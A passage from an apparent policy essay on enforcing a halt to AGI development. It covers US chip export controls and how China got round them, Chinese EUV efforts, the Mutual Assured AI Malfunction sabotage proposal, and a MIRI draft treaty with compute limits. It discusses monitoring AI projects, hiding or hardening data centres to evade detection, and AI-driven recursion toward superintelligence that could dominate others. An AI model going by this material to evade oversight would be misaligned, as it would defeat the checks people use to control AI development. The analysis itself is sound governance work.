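The role of suppliers gets less attention. After 1981 France declined to rebuild Osirak, although Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay. Iraq began designing a secret replacement in 1985, planning to use parts from the wreck, but dropped the project in 1988 before it had got past theoretical studies. The raid ended Iraq's pursuit of a bomb through reactors because France, which knew how to build them, would not build another. Iraq continued its search for a bomb because it could turn to uranium enrichment, for which West German companies sold it centrifuge technology.

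### How far the comparison with AI goes

Iran's enriched uranium is much like the AI chips and model weights that would survive the loss of the world's fabs. Each takes years of work to produce and remains usable after the factories are gone. Destroying three enrichment plants added about six months to the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb, because so much of the enrichment was already done. Surviving chips would similarly shorten the time needed to reach AGI, and model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied.

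The Osirak dispute also applies to AGI. Iraq still lacked a finished weapon design in 1991, so taking away its plutonium may not have set it back. If developers still lack an idea needed for AGI, as Byrnes believes, destroying chips might set them back only a little, or only as far as the lost experiments would have advanced them.

Secrecy would probably increase too. Governments learn much about AI from published papers, product releases and engineers who change jobs. Companies and states that expected another attack would have good reason to publish less and spread out their chips. Each attack could therefore make the next target harder to find. This is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a halt by repeated sabotage, as some strategists propose that rival AI powers threaten to do.

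The nuclear cases suggest that any attack on AI would come late in its development. The strikes that Kreps and Fuhrmann count as successful hit programmes at an early stage. The AI industry already has working products, a huge stock of hardware and tens of thousands of trained people, so it looks much more like Iran in 2025 than Syria in 2007.

The comparison with AI fails because Iraq earned nothing from the reported $10 billion it spent on its nuclear programme, and only Saddam's determination kept the programme going. AI chips earn their owners money, so replacing them would not need such determination. TSMC's profit in 2024 alone was larger than Iraq's reported spending, even after adjusting for inflation. It is also hard to imagine every chip buyer losing interest at once, as a single dictator could.

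The number of developers also matters. When Israel bombed Osirak, no one else was about to finish the bomb for Iraq. A strike on one country's AI industry would leave its rivals ahead. A strike on every country's AI industry would hit the attacker and its allies, and would leave no single defeated country to inspect. Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war to a coalition that could enforce the terms. AI inspections would have to cover the world's strongest states, including any that had carried out the strike.

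A simple bomb takes about as much uranium or plutonium in 2026 as it did in 1981, so a state that loses its stock has to make the same amount again. AI developers would also have less to replace each year, because their methods keep improving.

The delay might last longer for AI in one respect, because no single country can yet make leading-edge chips without foreign machines, whereas Iraq could plan a centrifuge plant with imported equipment and a few thousand scientists. This makes the AI supply chain more like Osirak, where one supplier's refusal closed off a whole route to a bomb. But France could refuse Iraq only because it still had the skill and the factories, and it didn't need to sell Iraq another reactor. After the loss of every fab, the suppliers would be rebuilding and eager to sell. The United States has been trying to withhold chips from China since 2022, but this works only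 for a government that still has chips.

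## US chip export controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it expected to refuse, for exports to China of the best AI chips and many of the machines that make them. The aim was to preserve an American lead. The controls test how quickly a rich and determined country gets round a denial of compute and how much work the denying government must do, but not whether anyone can stop AGI, since American companies kept buying all the AI chips they could get.

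Enforcing the US controls has been harder in one respect than enforcing a halt after the loss of every fab would be. Fabs outside China have kept making chips, and some of those chips reach Chinese buyers, whereas with no working fabs there would be no new chips to smuggle. Enforcement has been easier in other respects, because most of the companies that matter are American or in allied countries, and the US government has never had to impose the limits on itself.

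### Four years of revisions

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing speed and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, lowered the data speed of its H100 and sold this version in China as the H800. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, wrote in April 2025 that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-speed limit and added one on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 with very fast memory, which the new limits did not cover. The H20 is much slower than the banned H100 at training models but about 20 per cent faster at running trained ones.

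*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes how the 2023 revision also changed the way memory chips are measured, which freed CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, from the controls without any change to its manufacturing process.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because Chinese firms could still buy it separately. A January 2025 rule required chip factories to check their customers more carefully. It followed the discovery that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, had used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) from TSMC. That month the outgoing Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that covered some model weights as well as chips. The Trump administration announced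 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The next few changes were political decisions about how much to sell. In April 2025 the government stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision in July, and in August agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The Commerce Department wrote this decision into a rule in January 2026. It would judge licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips below a new and much higher performance limit. Sellers had to submit the chips for independent testing in the United States, and the volume of each product they shipped to China could be no more than half what they sold to American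 customers. Officials who favoured the sales argued that exports would keep China dependent on American hardware.

By 2026 the government was tightening the controls again. On 31 May it confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any subsidiary of a Chinese company, wherever it is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's newest chips through such subsidiaries for 18 months, and that Trump officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever allowed this.

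A bigger gap was that Chinese companies could rent computing time on chips they were not allowed to buy. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule aimed at data centres in third countries that sell remote access (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of arithmetic speed. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, that equals about 750 H100s, which is less than one per cent of a 100,000-chip training cluster.

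The November rule also added five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to those needing licences for advanced chips, because the government thought chips sent there were unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts roughly forty countries that already needed licences. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already above the limit had 90 days to obtain a licence, and that the limit also applies to groups of sites linked to work as one. The law firm says the controls have expanded steadily since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

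Congress was considering further controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to be able to verify their location, because the government knows little about where chips go after their first sale. The MATCH Act of April 2026 deals with chipmaking machines. ASML can still sell China many of its older machines and service those already there. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions, with a possible 90-day extension. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself, along with repairs and software updates at designated Chinese plants.

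The Dutch foreign minister said in November that he was working to stop the MATCH Act. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) quotes a figure of up to $9 billion in Chinese sales that ASML could lose. It also reports that critics resent that Nvidia is allowed to sell advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. In early December 2026 Congress was about to decide whether to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill.

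### How the effect wore off

Chinese companies bought early when they expected a ban. The plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the rule appeared, and the Institute for Progress reports that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. With the dies from TSMC, this was enough to make about a million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip at the time. The Commerce Department expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips from domestic parts in 2025, so a million chips would equal about five years of domestic production at that rate.

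Chinese fabs also stockpiled machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Chinese buyers accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. DUV machines print coarser patterns than the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the most advanced chips. ASML has never sold EUV machines to China. A ban that governments debated in public first would leave plenty of time for this kind of stockpiling, unlike a surprise attack on the chip industry, which would leave none.

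China obtained many more chips through legal sales of models designed to fall just under the limits, such as the H20, than through smuggling. About a million H20s were in China by April 2025, and three Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million for more than $16 billion. A separate rule forbade using H20s in supercomputers above a certain size. The Institute for Progress calculated that, to comply, the buyers would have needed around 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700 H20s, and thought it much more likely that they were building large clusters.

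Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. An H20 has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of an H100, so a million H20s are equivalent to roughly 150,000 H100s. If the smuggled chips were mostly of the H100's class, smuggling gave China about as much arithmetic capacity as legal sales of the H20 had. The H20s were more useful than this comparison suggests for running finished models, which depends heavily on memory. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US government halted H20 sales in April 2025.

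Better methods also weakened the controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, which came close to the best American ones, largely on H800s and H20s. The Institute for Progress attributes this to restrictions coming too late, since Nvidia had sold DeepSeek most of the chips legally. But DeepSeek's chief executive has said bans on advanced chips are a bigger problem for the company than money.

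Efficiency gains threaten a lead less than they would threaten a halt. The compute needed for a given result probably falls severalfold a year for everyone, so a Chinese developer who adopts a better method catches up only if American developers don't adopt it too. They usually do, and they have more chips to run it on.

### Chinese machines for making chips

China is also trying to replace ASML's machines with its own. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The main difficulty was getting mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.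 The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The prototype shows how much recovery depends on people who already know the work. Reuters' sources said copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, some of whom worked under false names. The laboratory also took parts from old ASML machines and used components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Starting from drawings would have been much harder, so Branwen's question about a China that could buy nothing from abroad remains unanswered.

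Progress since then has been slower than the Reuters report might suggest. In April 2026, The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) found experts very doubtful about mass production before 2030. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reported that the prototype had still produced no chips as of August. In October, the startup Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source, one component of a complete machine, and promised to bring it to market in three to five years. The startup claims 15 watts, while ASML introduced 250-watt-class sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. The two firms probably measure power at different points, which would make the real gap larger. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, experts consulted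 by Jo (2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years.

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines went on sale in 2019. China began recruiting for its effort in 2019, so it would take eleven years if it produces chips in 2030, and at least seventeen if the sceptics are right. These figures roughly agree with the earlier estimate of ten to twenty years for chip production to recover if the toolmakers were lost. They also suggest that the estimate assumes a fair amount of help from surviving engineers.

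China has moved faster on older lithography. In July 2026 a state-backed Shanghai company began mass-producing immersion DUV machines, the best that Chinese fabs can legally buy from abroad. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts this with the AI Futures Project's forecast, made the previous month, that commercial-scale production would come in the mid-2030s. The forecast may still be right about scale. James puts Chinese output at about five machines a year, against 130 for ASML, and Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, expects only limited commercial deployment.

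### The rolling technical threshold

These changes raise the question of where to set a limit when American and Chinese chips both keep improving. A fixed limit eventually falls below the quality of chips that Chinese factories can make. Banning chips between those two levels then costs American sellers money without denying China any quality. Some officials preferred to tie the limit to American chips, for example by selling China only the fourth-best. That limit rises whenever Nvidia releases a better chip, even if Chinese factories have made no progress.

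In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, to the commerce secretary. The United States would sell only chips marginally better than the best China can make domestically "at a commercially relevant scale". Intelligence agencies would assess Chinese production every year, and the Commerce Department would set limits on processing performance, performance density, data speed between chips and memory bandwidth.

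Suppose the best American chip has a speed of 100 and the best Chinese chip a speed of 20. A rule allowing exports of chips up to half the American speed would set the limit at 50, while a rolling threshold of 10 per cent above the Chinese speed would set it at 22. If American chips then doubled in speed and Chinese chips stayed the same, the first limit would rise to 100 and the second would stay at 22. Under the rolling threshold, Chinese buyers could import chips slightly faster than domestic ones, and the limit would rise only as Chinese chips improved.

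Chinese buyers could still buy a huge number of chips just under the threshold, which Moolenaar called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". He therefore proposed limiting China's total AI compute, including imports and domestic production, to 10 per cent of the American total. If Chinese factories supplied 4 per cent, China could import up to 6 per cent. The cap would fail once Chinese production passed 10 per cent, because the Commerce Department can refuse export licences but cannot close factories in China. The January 2026 rule is much weaker because it limits sales of each product to half of American sales of that product, without capping the total.

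A rolling threshold also depends on good intelligence about what Chinese factories can do. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China might be announcing prototypes partly to persuade Washington to lift its restrictions. Under Moolenaar's proposal, a convincing claim would automatically raise the limit, so analysts would have to distinguish prototypes from products every year, and officials would have to act on their findings.

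The threshold rises, whereas the limits in a worldwide halt would have to fall as methods improve. Moolenaar wanted to keep Chinese customers dependent on American hardware while China stayed behind, so he was content for Chinese compute to keep growing as long as American compute grew faster.

### Did the controls slow China or speed it up?

The evidence that the controls slowed China is fairly strong. In his letter Moolenaar compared the 200,000 Ascend chips expected from Huawei in 2025 with the 14 million or so AI chips that American companies were deploying that year, about 70 times as many. The comparison leaves out the chips China imported, so it exaggerates the gap in total compute, but it is a good indication of how far China was from supplying itself. The Ascend 910C also had perhaps 60 per cent of the H100's performance in running models. DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei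 chips and failed because of persistent technical problems.

In 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that China was about five years behind in advanced logic chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, lacks EUV machines, so it exposes each wafer several times with DUV machines. Hindustan Times reports that only about 40 per cent of the resulting chips work, against the usual 80, and quotes an analyst who thinks SMIC can't shrink its circuits any further with its current tools. TechInsights examined SMIC's newest process in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) and judged it adequate for phones but not for large data-centre chips. Even the people who told Reuters about the EUV prototype said that export restrictions had slowed China for years and constrained Huawei's advanced production.

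These figures do not show a severe compute shortage in China. Patel and colleagues also argued in 2024 that China had enough imported and domestic chips to build the largest training cluster in the world, if it gathered them in one place. Its largest known cluster was a third the size of the largest American ones because its chips were scattered among many owners. The Chinese government could have undone much of the controls' effect on large training runs by pooling those chips.

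The argument that the controls sped up China's self-sufficiency rests mostly on what China has built since. Local firms' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs, which had bought almost no foreign equipment in 2022, would spend $7.3 billion on it in 2024 and become the world's fourth-largest buyer. ASML's finance chief argues that the MATCH Act would push China further toward self-sufficiency. A ban on servicing ASML's machines might also let a Chinese rival hire ASML's local staff, get hold of the machines and take them apart.

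But China wanted its own chip industry well before October 2022. It had been recruiting foreign chip experts since 2019, the year it lost access to EUV, and its industrial plans had set targets for domestic chips years before that. Patel and colleagues expect Chinese toolmakers to take over the easier parts of the market with or without controls. They also point out that selling tools to China helps Chinese toolmakers copy them, because Chinese fabs install domestic machines beside foreign ones and run the same experiments on both. Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed with full access to foreign tools, and several of the people judging the controls have something at stake, such as ASML's revenue or a committee chairman's bill.

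Both effects are probably real, but they come at different times. Chinese developers have been short of chips since the first rules, while domestic machines will not matter on a large scale until the 2030s, if then. The shortage is therefore more important for someone who expects AGI within a few years, and the new industry for someone who expects it around 2050.

The controls can last only as long as China needs something that the United States and its allies can refuse to sell. Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that Washington could still leave China's existing fabs badly impaired or even inoperable within six months by cutting off equipment and service. That threat weakens each time China replaces a foreign tool with a domestic one. If the threat disappeared, a government that still wanted to hold China back would have to interfere with factories and data centres it had never supplied.

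## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the threat of repeated sabotage

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that great powers deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening this kind of interference. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a government has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because losing control of the AI would endanger everyone, while keeping control could let the rival dominate everyone else, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. It concludes that a great power that sees such a project coming will disable it, and that a government that expects this will have less reason to begin. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction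 (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other would launch its own in reply.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, could not tell whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction was a forecast or a recommendation. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, concluded that it was both. The forecast depends only on governments being frightened. Following the recommendation would also require governments to keep their own AI projects easy to see and easy to damage, which is a demanding condition.

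### From watching to escalation

Under MAIM, each government watches the other's AI projects, at first mostly by spying, and tells the other which projects it would not tolerate. Hendrycks's main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the watcher disables the project, starting with limited, covert sabotage. If the rival repairs the damage and carries on, the watcher's attacks become more open and more destructive. The last steps on this "escalation ladder" are attacks on buildings and then on targets unrelated to AI. The rival can stop at any step, and a small attack can serve as a warning if verbal warnings have failed.

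Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens to act before the dangerous AI exists. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare MAIM to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like MAIM may arise by default, and not necessarily through attacks, since governments might restrain their own developers to avoid provoking a rival. It would be stable only if each side could see the other's work well enough and had the means to sabotage it.

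### What repetition adds

Under MAIM, the effects of a single attack don't have to last, because the rival can attack again if the developer restarts. This is standing enforcement, in which each state polices the other without its permission.

How long repeated sabotage could hold back a developer depends on how reliably the enforcer stops each new attempt. If the enforcer stops every attempt with the same probability *p*, the developer can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) failures before one gets through. If each failure sets the developer back a year, the average delay is one year when the enforcer stops half of all attempts, nine years when it stops nine in ten, and 99 years when it stops 99 in a hundred. These are only averages, and an enforcer who stops nine in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of stopping ten in a row. Repeated attacks can therefore delay a developer far longer than a single one,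 but only if they hardly ever fail.

Developers would also learn from each failure, as Iran's engineers apparently did after Stuxnet. If the enforcer's chance of success fell by ten percentage points after every attempt, from 90 per cent to 80, then 70 and so on, the developer could expect between two and three failures instead of nine.

The enforcer might also get no second chance if it fails to stop a project in time. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could probably block every later attack. Iran's enemies, by contrast, could attack again after failing to destroy its uranium.

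Each failure may also set a project back by less than a year. David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers monitor training closely, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the end and could return to the last good copy of the model. In two tabletop exercises he took part in or followed, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both carried on more slowly. Abecassis had not seen a scenario in which unrestricted espionage, cyberwarfare or even open strikes halted AI development, though he admits that the sample is limited. The outcome of a game also depends on how much damage its designers and players think an attack would do. Still, if each failure sets a project back by a month, an enforcer who stops nine attempts in ten delays it by only nine months on average.

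Delaney estimates the probability that the whole argument holds, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent, a decent chance of some delay, "quite possibly much longer" than six months. Delaney treats whether the standoff would last for years as a separate question.

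### What an outsider can see in time

The enforcer has to detect each new attempt early enough to stop it. Abecassis asks whether rivals could detect and interrupt a given level of progress, and doubts that fully automated research is a good threshold for sabotage. It comes so late that rivals would have little time to notice and respond, and a developer can approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably visible already, because coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. It would be hard to say exactly when this became recursive.

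Abecassis considers drawing the line earlier, at models capable of automating research, but this is difficult too. Developers train models to program better, which usually makes them more useful for AI research as well. Developers can't reliably predict how good the next model will be at a particular task, and people often get more out of a model after training has finished. A foreign intelligence service presumably knows less than the developers do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of an attack would give a government leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat depends on a line that the government can't monitor without inspections.

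Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. If it were faster, inspections would let states commit to earlier lines. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to test the threshold.

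This answer works well for a sudden leap, which everyone would recognise. It is weaker for a gradual approach, because a developer who takes a small step without consequences learns that the next small step is probably safe too. On the charge of circularity, Hendrycks and Khoja seem to think that spying is enough at first and inspections can follow. They describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, so this is plausible for now.

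Spies would find new AI methods harder to track than new data centres. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, compute and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which took much less infrastructure than the leading American models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. He worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and trigger an attack, or that they might miss a new model design until it was too late.

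The number of sites an enforcer has to watch would also grow every year. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, and the enforcer would have to watch many ordinary sites instead of just a few enormous ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM makes things worse, but it doesn't show that an enforcer could keep catching new attempts.

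Abecassis would rather have states draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of chips in large data centres. Outsiders can watch both, and the enforcer would have far more time to react. He connects this to Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In effect, this would turn the 2021 idea of destroying every fab into a conditional threat that states could carry out again whenever someone rebuilt. Abecassis acknowledges that an earlier line would stop much more than superintelligence and that the world would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. Better methods would weaken the earlier line too, but more slowly than one drawn at the last moment.

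### Data centres that move, scatter or go underground

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would succeed often enough to deter anyone. A developer can rebuild a data centre, move its training to another, or spread the work over several sites. A determined enough government could put the whole project underground. Mazarr repeats a criticism he and two colleagues made in 2025, that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

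Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI projects are much more exposed than this. The leading data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily bury them, and powerful states could block the fragile supply chains for the best hardware for months or years. Protecting all of this would take money and time that a developer needs for research, so the threat of sabotage would slow a determined racer even if nobody carried it out. A government that hardened its projects while refusing inspections and negotiations would also reveal its intentions, making it easier for others to justify stronger measures.

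That argument is strongest for the first few years. A government pays most of the cost of a hardened site once, and every later attack has to get through it, but an enforcer's costs continue for as long as the threat does. So the balance probably shifts towards the developer over time, which is bad for a plan that relies on repetition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

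Supporters of MAIM therefore want governments to agree not to harden their projects. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM argued that some of these conditions could be imposed from outside, for instance by threatening any project that began a large underground data centre. Delaney lists another option for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, in which developers would stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see what they were doing.

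Weak security also makes models easier to steal. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The defender in the comments said theft was arguably a form of sabotage too, since it narrows the gap between rivals. That makes sense if the aim is to keep two powers level, but if the aim is to keep anyone from building AGI, a theft leaves the enforcer with two advanced projects to watch instead of one.

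Two RAND proposals take the opposite approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. They think this would deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening parts of the industry, and that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. If either government took this advice, it would be removing the vulnerability on which MAIM depends.

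### Would the next attack still come?

A threat of repeated attacks also has to remain believable after the first one. Wildeford and Delaney argue that threats of retaliation could deter the attacks themselves. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes seriously the opposite possibility, that a country might risk nuclear war to avoid a threat to its sovereignty. Both reactions are plausible, and a government planning an attack would not know which to expect.

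Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, made a simpler objection. A state that gives up its project because of the threat loses the project, and a state that ignores the threat and suffers an attack also loses the project. Since stopping costs about as much as being stopped, it might as well try. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion. If sabotage only delays a project, it is a small cost to set against the prospect of dominating the world, so the threat would have to extend to things other than AI. That would make it more frightening and also much more dangerous. (He allows that leaders are often cautious, and might not want to gamble a huge investment on a project that was likely to fail.)

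Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Escalating interventions would show the state how worried its rivals were, encourage it to choose less risky methods, and make it spend money on defence. They don't believe any state would in practice keep going regardless of the consequences. But this reply is a large concession, because if a state did keep going, MAIM would become a series of real attacks, each of which the state's rivals would have to be willing to carry out.

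The repeated strikes on Iran brought losses for the attackers even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China has them, so an American government would take a much larger risk with each attack. One attack might convince a rival that more will follow, but it might equally lead the attacker's own public to think that one was enough.

Critics at RAND also think that MAIM gets the nuclear comparison backwards. Mazarr argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM bases stability on a constant threat of striking first. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say such comparisons are unhelpful, because MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on knowing who carried out an attack. Secret sabotage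 can indeed delay a project without anyone claiming it, but a state that doesn't know who sabotaged it, or why, can't easily tell what would make the attacks stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the difference from a nuclear standoff precise. Suppose that a first strike succeeds with probability π, costs *I* to carry out, and brings damage *D* in retaliation if it fails. The attacker breaks even when the value of victory is

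*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and the strike has an even chance of success, victory must be worth 102 to justify the attempt. If the chance is one in a hundred, victory must be worth 10,000. A credible threat of retaliation therefore makes attacking very unattractive. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser can't make that threat, because whoever gets an aligned AGI first dominates the other side completely. If the leader's AGI is misaligned, both sides are ruined. Since the loser can't retaliate afterwards, it has to act beforehand, and MAIM proposes sabotage as the way to do this. The inability to retaliate also gives each side a strong reason to act too early.

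Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this danger. They expect that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing from their rivals. They argue that frightened governments will be tempted to attack anyway, and that agreed warnings, transparency and an escalation ladder would make uncontrolled escalation less likely. They may well be right, but the two governments would have to talk frankly about attacks on each other before either was desperate.

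### A threat that governments have not adopted

Abecassis wondered in 2025 why nobody was already using threats or sabotage against AI progress, apart from export controls. One answer is that governments don't yet see superintelligence the way MAIM assumes. Mazarr writes that American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, and he doubts that any single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, governments have much less reason to attack, but an enforcer who wanted to stop AGI would also have no obvious moment to act.

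American officials have mostly agreed that the stakes are enormous but, contrary to MAIM, have favoured racing to AGI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and doubt that China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. They think the United States could provoke the race it fears. Statements like Trump's would give a worried rival a reason to prepare for sabotage and make it politically harder for an American president to back down if the sabotage came.

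Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold off superintelligence and the conflict over it "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better. Delaney also thinks the standoff's chance of lasting for years or decades depends on verification, because a government that can't confirm its rival has stopped will be tempted to break out first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to help, since wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. Sabotage would give them a way to stop violations, but they would still need inspectors to detect most of them, and the inspected state would have to let the inspectors in.

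## An international halt with limits that tighten

Sabotage works only on projects that somebody has found, and governments try to hide projects that they expect others to attack. Under a treaty, governments would agree in advance to let inspectors look. Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote the full text of such a treaty, which they first published in November 2025. They want a halt that could last for decades, with limits that officials can lower as methods improve. (They were not the first to try. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.)

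### What the draft would limit

The draft has fifteen articles, and members promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone develop it on their territory. The limits take effect long before superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits computation instead of abilities. It measures chips against Nvidia's H100.

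| What the limit covers | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run without oversight | 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Chips outside monitored sites | 16 H100s or the equivalent | Must move to a declared site |

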